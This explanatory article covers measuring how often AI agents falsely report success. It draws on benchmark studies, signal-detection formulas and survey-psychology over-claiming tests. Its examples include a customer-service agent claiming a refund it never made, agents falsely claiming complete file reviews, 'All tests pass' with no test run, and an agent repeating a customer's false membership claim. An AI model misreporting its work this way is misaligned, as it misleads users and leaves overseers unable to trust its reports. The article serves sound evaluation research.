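# Detecting success-signaling bias in AI models' reports of their own performance

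## What success-signaling bias is

Success-signaling bias is a systematic tendency of AI models to report success on their own tasks more often than the verified outcomes and the available evidence support. The problem is most pressing for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. This is because users often read only an agent's final message.

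*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund. The database held no record of it. A crash or a refusal would have alerted someone, but here the customer leaves satisfied and the refund never arrives.

### Reports and outcomes

A self-report is what a model says about its own work, including whether it succeeded, what it did, and what went wrong. It is usually the model's closing message, but it can be as short as one field in a form. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks such as payments and shopping, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs that Advani examined there wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani left them out of the analysis because their unvarying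 answers carried no self-assessment.

The verified outcome is success or failure according to a check that does not rely on the model's own report. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that most of Advani's data comes from, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required.

Such checks can also be wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs on the predecessor of tau2-bench and found a task whose check treated any change to the database as a failure. In one run, the airline's rules forbade the cancellation a customer wanted, so the agent offered a new booking, which the rules allowed. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking and truthfully reported it, the run would have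 counted as a failure and the report as a false claim of success.

Setting reports against outcomes gives four combinations:

| | Verified success | Verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports success | True success | False success |
| Model reports failure | False failure | Honest failure |

The refund case is a false success, a report of success on a task whose verified outcome is failure. An honest failure is a failed task that the model reports as failed, as when an agent states that it cannot apply a discount and transfers the customer to a human.

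*From Language to Action* (2026) fills in a table of this kind for language models that control a simulated robot, comparing the success each model believed it had achieved with the state of the simulated world. Every model that failed any trials counted some of those failures as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 judged all of its trials successful. Claude did not fail any trials, so its results don't show how it would have reported a failure.

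Real reports do not always fit the two rows. Advani sorted 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs by the wording of their closing messages and classified 616 as false successes and 753 as honest failures. The closing messages of the other 361 contained both kinds of language or neither.

### Claims about the work itself

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's action log shows it did not do. The action log is the full record of an agent's tool calls and their results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the software around the model records the log as the calls happen, so the agent does not write it. An overclaim differs from a false success, which misstates the outcome rather than the work, and either can occur without the other.

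An agent can overclaim even when it succeeds at its task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review collections of files that contained planted defects. In one task, agents had to review 221 files containing four defects and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Suppose an agent opens 180 of the files, finds all four defects, rightly advises against the release and adds that it read every file. A check on the defects would record a success, even though the agent made a false claim about the 41 files it never opened.

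The example is invented, but overclaims do occur in runs that also produce useful work. In the experiment, runs that falsely claimed a complete review still reported 517 of 1,237 planted defects, about 42 percent, compared with 68 percent for runs that looked into every file. Cao and colleagues found mismatches between words and actions even in runs that received full marks. They manually reviewed 63 such runs by Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks, all of which a judge model had flagged for some violation. In 14, the agent's words did not match its tool calls, typically because a customer agreed to a transfer that the agent never made. Four of the 14 mismatches occurred because the simulator ended the conversation too early.

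Leaving something out of a report is different from claiming work that never happened. Of the 774 incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues counted, 213 contained neither a claim of completeness nor a mention of the gap. They reasonably class these as misleading. Some omission is unavoidable, though. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, the closing message referred to about one action in eleven, and a report that covered them all would have been as long as the log.

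### Neighboring kinds of error

Random error produces both false successes and false failures. An agent that misreads its result one time in ten, whether it succeeded or failed, and fails 80 tasks out of 100 will report eight false successes and two false failures. The error rate is the same for both groups, and the false successes are more numerous only because the agent failed more often, so the difference in counts is not evidence of bias.

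Overconfidence means overestimating one's chances of success or one's accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would not. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which both human participants and four language models expected to do better than they did at trivia questions and at predicting football games. A model forecasting its performance has little information beyond the task itself. When it reports on its performance afterwards, the tool results are already in its context, so an agent that forecasts badly could still report accurately. Overconfidence can contribute to a biased report, and the two may be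 hard to distinguish in a given case.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how false success relates to factual hallucination, which means making false statements about the world or a supplied text. Advani is willing to see false success as a form of hallucination about task completion. Smyth and colleagues keep overclaims separate because the evidence against an overclaim is the agent's own tool record, which the agent already has. Keeping them separate seems more useful for measurement, because investigators then know to check the tool record, and because a model could be reliable about geography but unreliable about which files it opened.

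Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed. Cao and colleagues report a case in which a customer falsely insisted on being a Gold member. The agent, GPT-5, looked up the account and found a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member in its note to a human colleague. The run received full marks even though this statement was false and damaging. However, the statement repeats the customer's claim and does not exaggerate the agent's own performance. The file-review prompts used by Smyth and colleagues, by contrast, contained no opinion for a model to repeat.

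A false success or an overclaim need not be a deliberate lie, which requires the speaker to know the statement is false and intend to deceive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich quote a closing message that reads "All tests pass." The log for that session contains text searches through the test files but no command that runs a test. The unsupported claim could come from an intention to mislead, from confusing reading tests with running them, or from a habit of ending coding sessions with that phrase. They write that their data do not show intent. A model that lied often enough in favor of success would have a success-signaling bias, but a model with no intentions could also have one.

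### Why one false report is not enough

A single false report can have a cause outside the model. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the tool's output began with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 from that year. An agent that tells the user the archive has 20 documents from 1920 is wrong, but it has read the tool's output correctly.

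Jeffries then gave three models the same search results in two wordings, one that omitted the results' limits and one that stated them. For incomplete result counts, the share of answers with an unsupported claim fell from 62 percent to zero with the fuller wording. That wording sometimes also told the agent how to treat the result, which may explain part of the drop. The fuller wording hardly helped when users asked for the ID number of a page scan and the tool output contained only a document's number. Agents still made an unsupported claim in 94 percent of those answers, mostly by giving the document's number as the scan's, even though a label identified it as the document's. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the agent lacked the evidence or had it and made the claim anyway.

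A pattern across many tasks can distinguish success-signaling bias from misleading tool messages and random errors. If the tasks and tools vary, no single misleading message explains all the false reports, and random errors turn failures into reported successes and successes into reported failures at similar rates. Bias is the remaining tendency to report success when the agent had the evidence to report otherwise. Advani's figures provide part of the evidence needed to detect it. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 percent (GPT-5.2) to 79 percent (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview). The models worked on the same benchmark, so its tools can hardly account for the whole spread, although the models did not all fail the same tasks. But Advani did not sort the successful runs by how the agents described them, so the figures lack the false reports of failure needed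 to distinguish bias from noise.

### The parallel with people

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem in people's answers, called social desirability bias. This is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, such as claiming to have voted or understating how much one drinks. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued for dividing it into self-deception, a flattering view of oneself that the respondent sincerely holds, and impression management, the shaping of answers for an audience. These were the two main factors he found in a factor analysis of the questionnaires then in common use.

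If conscious impression management is distinct from sincere belief, an audience should affect it more. Paulhus compared answers given anonymously and in public, and scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, later versions of this division classify self-flattery both by how aware people are of it and by whether it concerns competence and drive or getting along with others. The division is standard but not settled. In *Social Desirability and Self-Reports*, Dodaj tested a version of it in 2012 on 200 students, who answered honestly, then as an ideal applicant for a manager's job, then as an ideal applicant for a teacher's. The results partly supported the division by content but did not support the division between conscious and unconscious distortion.

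Applying any of this to models assumes that their answers about their own work are systematically biased toward what looks good, and that changing the question, the audience or the consequences can reveal the bias. It does not assume that the model feels pride, fears blame or wants anything. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) describe one way such a bias could arise. They gave psychological questionnaires to language models and found that some rejected statements about distress when answering as themselves but accepted them when playing a typical person. In the quarter of models that rejected such statements most, scores rose from 0.19 when they answered as themselves to 0.47 when they simulated a human, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plisiecki and colleagues call this socially desirable responding "by proxy". By this they mean that whoever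 prepared the training data manages the impression, and the model's answers follow a trained policy. They studied claims about inner experience, so their results do not show that reports about finished tasks work the same way. But the idea could easily extend to those reports if training rewarded answers that sounded successful.

The analogy has limits. Plisiecki and colleagues object to giving models human questionnaires and scoring the answers as if they came from a person, since nobody has shown that the scores measure the same thing. They also found that a general tendency to agree with statements accounted for nearly all of the correlation between their two scales. An agent's yes to "Did you succeed?" may likewise reflect a tendency to agree. The distinction between self-deception and impression management depends on what a respondent sincerely believes, which is hard to establish even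 in people. With a model, an experimenter can at least observe whether the false report persists when the apparent audience or the stakes change.

Survey research offers four kinds of method for detecting the bias. The first compares an answer with a record that the respondent did not write, which for an agent means the state of a database or the action log. The second uses foils, which ask about things that do not exist or set tasks that nobody can complete, so any claim to know the thing or to have done the task is false. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* traces this technique to work by Paulhus and Bruce in 1990. The third changes the consequences of answering, either by making a false answer seem riskier or by removing the penalty for an honest one. In the bogus pipeline, for example, respondents believe that a machine can detect false answers. The fourth, indirect questioning, estimates how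 common an answer is in a group without revealing any individual's answer.

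## How to compute the bias from reports and verified outcomes

Checking an agent's reports against records gives four counts, one for each combination of report and outcome. Researchers can summarize these counts with several measures, and two agents that look equally biased on one can look very different on another.

### The gap and the error rates

The simplest measures are shares:

- H is the share of verified successes that the agent reports as successes.
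- F, the false success rate, is the share of verified failures that the agent reports as successes.
- The false failure rate is the share of verified successes that the agent reports as failures, or 1 − H.
- The signed gap is the reported success rate minus the verified success rate.

Two hypothetical agents each attempt 200 tasks. Agent A passes 140 and reports success on 138 of those and on 30 of its 60 failures. Agent B passes 190 and reports success on 187 of those and on 5 of its 10 failures.

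| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success rate | 70% | 95% |
| Reported success rate | 84% | 96% |
| Signed gap | 14 points | 1 point |
| False success rate | 50% | 50% |
| False failure rate | 1.4% | 1.6% |

When either agent fails, there is an even chance that its report admits it. A's gap is much larger because A fails six times as often:

gap = P(failure) × F − P(success) × (1 − H)

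The gap measures how far the self-reported success rate exceeds the real one. A user who has just read "done" needs to know the share of success reports that are false, which is 30 in 168 for A (18 percent) and 5 in 192 for B (under 3 percent).

The gap is a poor measure of bias, though. The agent described earlier, which misreads one result in ten, has a gap of +6 points if it fails 80 tasks out of 100 and −6 points if it passes 80. *The End of Overconfidence* (Krueger and Heck, 2021) describes the same effect in people, who tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones simply because their self-estimates track their scores imperfectly. Noise alone would therefore produce a positive gap on a hard benchmark.

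The false success rate alone is also not enough to show bias, because an agent that decided each report by a coin flip would have a rate of 50 percent, the same as A and B, without favoring success.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Applied to agents, it assumes that each finished task leaves the agent with some amount of evidence that it succeeded. The evidence is stronger on average after successes than after failures, but the two ranges overlap. The agent reports success when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Nobody observes this evidence directly, so researchers infer the rest from H and F:

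d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence after a success and the average evidence after a failure. When d′ is zero, the reports carry no information about the outcome. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those two averages, and a negative value means the agent leans toward reporting "success."

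For A, z(H) is 2.19 and z(F) is 0, so d′ is 2.19 and c is −1.09. B's values are almost the same, 2.15 and −1.07. The coin-flipper scores zero on both. The agent that misreads one result in ten has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero, so its mistakes don't favor reporting either success or failure.

The distinction affects what a developer should fix. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. Likewise, an agent with a low d′ may need better evidence, such as test results, while an agent with a very negative c already has evidence that it isn't using.

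Psychologists faced the same choice of measure when scoring people's claims to know things that do not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) chose c over the raw rate of false claims because that rate often rises and falls with the rate of true claims.

Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve after successes and after failures, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers and that the equal spread is especially doubtful. Equal spread is also doubtful for agents, since some failures end in an explicit error message and others leave no trace. If the assumption is wrong, a change in criterion alone can make d′ appear to change.

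### When an agent should lean toward success

Suppose the evidence is equally typical of success and failure. B passes 95 percent of its tasks, so "success" would still be the right guess 95 percent of the time. An agent that usually succeeds should therefore lean toward reporting success, and the theory can be used to calculate how much.

Put zero at the midpoint, so that the evidence averages +d′/2 after successes and −d′/2 after failures. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, evidence of strength x is then e^(d′x) times as likely after a success as after a failure. To get the most reports right, the agent should say "success" whenever success is the more probable outcome:

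P(success) × e^(d′x) > P(failure)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the accuracy-maximizing criterion:

c* = ln(P(failure)/P(success))/d′

For A, c* is ln(60/140)/2.19, or −0.39. A's actual criterion of −1.09 is far more liberal. At c*, A would report about 14 of its failures as successes and about 10 of its successes as failures, making 24 errors instead of 32. B's optimum is ln(10/190)/2.15, or −1.37, so at −1.07 B reports success slightly too rarely. At its optimum, B would report about six of its ten failures as successes, so a reporter can have a false success rate above 60 percent even when it makes the best possible use of its evidence.

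Advani found that false success rates were higher on easier tasks and attributes this to agents claiming completion after little exploration. Another possible explanation is that the agents report whatever is most likely to be accurate, since a reporter that only maximized accuracy would also show higher false success rates on tasks it usually passes.

The formula assumes that the agent knows how often it passes. A's criterion would be optimal for an agent with a pass rate of 92 percent, so A's reports might reflect an overestimate of its own ability, which would fit the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured. On hard tasks, comparing c with c* can also make an even-handed agent look biased. The agent that misreads one result in ten and fails 80 percent of its tasks has a c of zero and a c* of +0.54, so it counts as "too liberal" even though it treats successes and failures alike.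 A sensible rule is to suspect success-signaling bias only when c is below both zero and c*, which is true of A but not of B, whose c is below zero but not below c*.

### When one error costs more than the other

Maximizing accuracy treats a false success and a false failure as equally bad, which they rarely are. The airline customer with the phantom refund lost $686, whereas a false report of failure would have cost someone a second look at the database. If a false success costs k times as much as a false failure, the best criterion becomes:

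c* = (ln(P(failure)/P(success)) + ln k)/d′

This is a special case of the formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (2021), where Locke and Robinson assign a payoff to each of the four outcomes. When k is 10, A's optimum rises to +0.66 and B's to −0.30. B was slightly too cautious when the two errors were weighted equally, but now it is too ready to report success.

Locke and Robinson apply the idea to an experiment in which people identified tones. A correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low," so the optimal criterion was about −0.4. Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05. People earned less money with a criterion close to zero than they would have with the optimal one, even though zero looks neutral.

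The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how harmful a false success would have to be, relative to a false failure, for a model's actual criterion to be optimal. B's criterion would be optimal if a false success were about 1.9 times as harmful as a false failure. A's would be optimal only if a false success were about a fifth as harmful, and few users would agree with that weighting. Publishing this ratio lets readers judge the reports by how harmful each error would be to them.

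Users' costs are a better basis for the formula than the training reward, because users rely on the reports. If training rewarded messages that sounded successful, the resulting criterion could be optimal for collecting that reward and still serve users badly. A study that calls an agent biased should state the value of k it assumes.

### Bias and error in people

Social psychologists have had a similar argument about self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself as better than others or better than the facts warrant. They usually measure it by subtracting, for example, a person's actual test score from the score the person expected. Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf (2017) object in *Self-enhancement* that these differences do not distinguish a general tendency to claim excellence from a false claim of it.

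Heck (2017), in *Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, uses "bias" for claiming to be better than average and "error" for making that claim when it is false. In one study, 189 people took a 20-question sports quiz and then estimated their own score and the average person's. Of these, 123 showed bias by rating themselves above average. Comparing their actual scores with the median showed that 79 of them were right and 44 were in error. Subtracting each person's actual score from their estimate instead flagged 89 people as self-enhancers, only 34 of whom were among the 44 who had wrongly claimed to be above average.

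For agents, Heck's bias is the reported success rate and Heck's error is a false success. Agent B claims success more often than agent A (192 times against 168) but makes far fewer false claims (5 against 30). Counting only claims would rank the two agents in the wrong order.

Heck's "bias" can be entirely justified, so it is a weaker criticism than success-signaling bias. Heck's "error" does not depend on how reasonable the claim was. Someone who had every reason to expect a good score but fell one point short commits the same error as someone who boasted without any basis. Comparing c with c* takes reasonableness into account, because it tests whether the whole pattern of claims makes sense given the evidence and the pass rate.

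In the same line of research, Heck and Krueger (2016, *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*) asked people to rate fictional test-takers. Raters who knew only the test-takers' claims judged those who claimed to be above average as more competent but less moral. When raters also knew the results, they judged people who had made the claim falsely as much less competent than those who had made it correctly. The benefit of reporting success therefore depends partly on whether anyone checks the report.

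### Vague reports and partial success

The formulas require each report to be classified as a claim of success or an admission of failure, but agents' reports are often unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones can hide a lot of uncertainty. Among the 1,730 failures in Advani's data, 361 had unclear closing messages. Excluding these gives a false success rate of 45 percent, counting them all as admissions of failure gives 36 percent, and counting them all as claims of success gives 56 percent. Reporting both extremes is more honest than choosing one, and researchers should set the coding rule before they see the outcomes.

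Researchers can also use hedged reports. Stanislaw and Todorov describe rating tasks, in which people give a rating on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can similarly sort reports into clear success, hedged and clear failure, then compute H and F twice, counting the hedged reports first as successes and then as failures. This gives two points on the curve that relates H to F. With four or more categories, researchers can begin to test the equal-spread assumption.

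When a task can be partly completed, it is better to compare claims and outcomes for each requirement than for the task as a whole. If an agent meets eight of ten requirements, a checker that requires all ten records a failure. "Everything is finished" is then a false success. "Eight of the ten are finished" is accurate, but a coder who labels it "success" will wrongly count it as a false success too. The ten separate comparisons still come from a single attempt, so they are not ten independent observations.

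Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, c has no finite value when H or F is 0 or 1, as happens when an agent always reports success. One remedy that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the number of success reports in each group and 1 to the number of tasks. Zero false successes in 10 failures then gives a rate of 4.5 percent, while zero in 100 gives 0.5 percent. In such cases the sample size largely determines c, so the raw counts should appear beside it.

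### Repeated runs and rare failures

Researchers often run each task several times, and runs of the same task tend to resemble one another. Suppose A's 60 failures come from 12 tasks that it failed five times each, and that it reports the same way every time it fails a given task. The data then contain only 12 independent observations, and the 95 percent interval around A's false success rate widens from 37–63 percent to 21–79 percent.

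The usual solution is to resample whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this for 15 tasks with five runs each, and notes that intervals computed over single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, cites a larger difference from work by Miller, in which standard errors that allowed for repeated sampling were more than three times the usual ones.

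Repeating the same tasks helps only a little. On 99 coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 14 percent for the median model. New tasks are usually a better use of the budget. With few tasks, even the standard adjustment for clustering can give misleading intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

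Agents that perform better have fewer failures to study. B's false success rate is based on ten failures, and its exact 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 81 percent. If H stays fixed, the comparison with c* still gives the same result at both ends of each agent's interval. B is no more liberal than its optimum, and A is too liberal.

If an agent reports none of its n failures as successes, the true rate r at which it does so may still be well above zero. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no false successes is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on r of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to safety tests, where zero harmful answers to 520 prompts still leaves a possible rate of up to 0.57 percent.

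For false successes, n is the number of failures. If B had correctly reported all ten of its failures, the exact formula would give a ceiling of 26 percent. Dividing 3 by B's 200 tasks would wrongly give 1.5 percent. Lowering the ceiling to 1 percent requires 299 failures, and an agent like B would need almost 6,000 tasks to produce that many.

### When the grader or the record is wrong

Everything so far has treated the verified outcome as correct. Many studies rely on a judge model, which makes mistakes of its own. Two numbers describe them: the grader's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. (This is the medical-testing sense of sensitivity, not d′.) The grader's observed pass rate mixes correct passes with wrong ones:

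observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On average, this judge would pass 72 percent of A's tasks, and the correction recovers the true figure: (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.70. It would pass 87 percent of B's tasks, although B really completed 95 percent. The signed gap would therefore appear to be 12 points for A instead of 14, and 9 points for B instead of 1.

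The false success rates are distorted even more. The judge would wrongly fail 19 of B's 190 successes and correctly fail 7 of its 10 failures. B truthfully reported success on nearly all of those 19, so its false success rate would appear to be 85 percent instead of 50. A's would rise to 62 percent. The fix is to apply the correction separately to the tasks the agent reported as successes and those it reported as failures, then rebuild the four counts.

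Survey researchers face the same problem in record-check studies, which compare people's answers with official records. For example, they may ask people whether they voted and then look them up in the voting records. A misspelled name, a change of address or a clerk's mistake can keep researchers from finding the record of someone who did vote, so a truthful answer looks false. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 respondents voted and say so, and that half of the 100 nonvoters falsely claim to have voted. If researchers fail to find the records of 10 percent of the voters, they wrongly count 90 truthful people as nonvoters. They would then find that 74 percent of apparent nonvoters claim to have voted, when the true rate among nonvoters is 50 percent.

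The correction assumes that the grader errs equally often regardless of what the agent reports. This assumption probably fails for a judge model that reads the agent's closing message, because Advani found that judges mark tasks as complete based on the same confident wording that is typical of false successes. In the extreme case, a judge that accepted every claim of success would detect no false ones.

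Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The second value was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by a number that small magnifies any estimation error. Fiedler also found a case in which applying the error rates measured on one model to both produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order.

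Researchers who use a judge therefore need to check a sample of its verdicts by hand, with separate samples for each agent's reported successes and reported failures. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with their example judge and an observed pass rate of 30 percent, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 hand-checked cases, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of tasks.

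## Fake survey items and impossible tasks

In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people in a consumer survey to rate how familiar they were with items that did not exist. Every claim of familiarity was false, so the researchers could measure exaggeration by adding up the claims. Paulhus and colleagues, who recount this history, turned the idea into a standard test. When the items are nonexistent, researchers don't have to check answers against records, which can be missing or wrong.

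### How the over-claiming technique works

If a list contains only foils, a respondent who claims to know a third of them may be boasting, or may just be poor at telling real terms from invented ones. In 1990 Paulhus and Bruce mixed foils with real items so that they could score knowledge and bias separately. Over-claiming in their sense is about knowledge, whereas an agent's overclaim is about work it did not do.

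Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts, life sciences and consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and three foils, so 20 percent of the items are invented. Respondents rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) prints a sample page, where the physical sciences list includes the Manhattan Project, plate tectonics and the photon alongside the foils "cholarine," "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax."

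To score the answers, researchers choose a cutoff, for example by counting any rating above 0 as a claim. They then compute the share of the 120 real items and the share of the 30 foils that a respondent claims to know. Paulhus and Harms describe a simple scoring method in which the difference between the two shares measures knowledge and their sum measures bias. Suppose one person claims 50 percent of the real items and 10 percent of the foils, and another claims 80 percent and 40 percent. Both score 40 for knowledge, but the first scores 60 for bias and the second scores 120.

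The standard scoring uses the signal-detection measures d′ and c instead, with the sign of c reversed so that a higher score means more claiming. Researchers repeat the calculation at all six possible cutoffs and average the results.

For familiarity ratings, the bias score is only useful for comparing people. At the lowest cutoff, the students in the first study by Paulhus and colleagues claimed 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the foils. The formulas used for agents' reports convert those averages to a c of +0.41, which looks like a bias toward modesty. But many students had presumably never met some of the real items, and someone who has never heard of hydroponics is telling the truth when they say so. An agent that reports failure on a task it completed is wrong. Zero is therefore a meaningful reference point for agents' reports but not for familiarity ratings.

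### Four studies of students

In four studies, Paulhus and colleagues compared the bias score with a questionnaire measure of narcissism, a trait that involves claiming to be superior. The last column gives correlations or standardized regression coefficients, for which 1 would be a perfect relationship.

| Study | Participants | Design | Link with narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 students | Members of small discussion groups rated one another after seven weekly meetings | 0.35 |
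| 2 | 239 students | Researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about the foils | 0.26 |
| 3 | 76 students | Participants answered honestly, then tried to make the best possible impression | 0.21 honest, 0.17 faking |
| 4 | 157 students | Participants answered at home, and people who knew them well supplied ratings | 0.19 |

The first study also showed that the two scores measure different things. The knowledge score predicted results on an IQ test (0.52), while the bias score predicted how much group members thought a student bragged and acted egotistically (0.35). Students with high bias scores also tended to rate their own intelligence higher than their IQ results warranted.

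In the second study, the cover sheet told some students that certain items did not exist and told the others that certain items were very difficult. The warned students claimed less. Narcissistic students still claimed more than the rest, and the warning did not measurably change the difference. The researchers analyzed only those warned students who remembered the warning, so the result applies to people who paid attention. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the students whether they had seen a warning. Narcissistic students were more likely to say yes whether or not their sheet had one, so the question worked as another foil for the unwarned students.

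All participants in the third study knew about the foils, but their bias scores still rose when the researchers asked them to appear as impressive as possible. Everyone gave honest answers first, so repetition could have contributed to the rise, but Paulhus and colleagues cite other research in which repetition had only a small effect.

In the fourth study, students with high bias scores described themselves as better adjusted and higher in self-esteem, but their friends and relatives did not rate them as better adjusted. Across the four studies, bias scores reflected both stable differences between people and the pressure of the situation.

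### Disputes over what the score measures

Many foils resemble real terms. "Cholarine" looks like both choline and chlorine, and "plates of parallax" sounds like plate tectonics, so a person could sincerely believe they had seen them before. This false familiarity may grow with expertise, because a chemist knows more words that look like "cholarine." Paulhus and colleagues acknowledge that someone with accurate knowledge of authors could still claim to recognize foils that seem vaguely familiar.

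The formulas cannot remove this problem. If wide reading makes real terms and lookalike foils feel more familiar by the same amount, the person claims to know more of both, and the bias score rises even though they are no more willing to claim knowledge on weak evidence.

Part of the reply is that Paulhus and colleagues always control for the knowledge score when they use the bias score to predict something else. Paulhus and Harms also found a negative correlation between the two scores (−0.26), so the people who were best at telling real items from foils were not generally the ones who claimed the most. This is reassuring about general knowledge, but less so about experts answering questions in their own field. The third study gives a better answer, because the same people claimed more when asked to impress, even though they had not become more expert.

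Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers on any scale. In a preliminary study of 44 students, Paulhus and Bruce reversed the rating scale for one category. Scores for that category remained just as closely related to scores for the others, which would not happen if people were simply choosing high numbers.

Critics have also noted that the bias score correlates only weakly with other measures of socially desirable answering. It did not correlate significantly with a standard scale of impression management in either of the two studies that compared them (−0.15 and −0.06). Paulhus and colleagues reply that their students had little to gain from lying, so the score picked up exaggerations that the students believed. As evidence, they cite its correlations with a scale of self-deceptive enhancement (0.30 and 0.24). If they are right, a high score from someone with nothing to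 gain is not evidence of a conscious lie.

The link with narcissism is also less secure than the four studies suggest. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) lists several later studies that did not reproduce the earlier pattern of correlations with personality. *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*, from Paulhus's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, offers a possible explanation, which is that bias goes with narcissism only when respondents value the kind of knowledge in question. This is plausible, since few people would boast about a subject they don't care about. If so, a questionnaire on a subject respondents don't value could miss people who exaggerate a great deal about other subjects.

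Employers would like to use foils to catch job applicants who fake, but studies conflict on whether this works. Bing and colleagues found that over-claiming indicated faking when participants completed an academic questionnaire as part of an imaginary university application. Feeney and Goffin also used an academic questionnaire, but their participants applied for an imaginary retail job, and over-claiming was only very weakly related to faking. Dunlop and colleagues think the results differ because of what a false claim could achieve in each setting. People fake when they want the outcome, believe that faking will help them get it and feel able to fake successfully. Claiming to know an obscure novelist might help someone get into university but is unlikely to help them get a job in a shop.

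They tested this explanation in three ways:

- Among 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs, over-claiming on a questionnaire about job-relevant knowledge went with other signs of faking. Those signs, such as high scores on social desirability scales, are themselves imperfect.
- In an experiment with 252 people, a simulated job application increased over-claiming more on job-relevant items than on irrelevant ones, compared with instructions to answer honestly.
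- In another experiment, 259 people over-claimed more in a selection test than in a research questionnaire, and those who over-claimed in the selection test were more likely to behave badly afterwards.

The experiments are more convincing than the field study because each person answered under both conditions. They support using foils to detect a change in how readily people exaggerate. But claiming to know one invented term doesn't show that an individual applicant lied, because the term may have mistakenly seemed familiar.

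### Why a language model can pass the questionnaire

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of cognitive and personality tests several times over about six weeks. The set included the over-claiming questionnaire, which Speed hoped would capture the model's tendency to make things up. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score the first two times, so Speed concluded that the questionnaire would not reveal hallucination and dropped it.

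GPT-3.5 may have seen the answers in training. The sample page that Paulhus and Harms published marks the foils with asterisks, although it covers only 15 of the 150 items. Speed did not consider contamination a major concern, because many of the tests were hard to find and the model's answers on others varied between occasions. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 had learned from an enormous amount of text in which real terms occur often and "cholarine" hardly ever does. Either way, a perfect score is uninformative about bias, because it leaves the signal-detection formulas without a finite value and could mean that the items were too easy.

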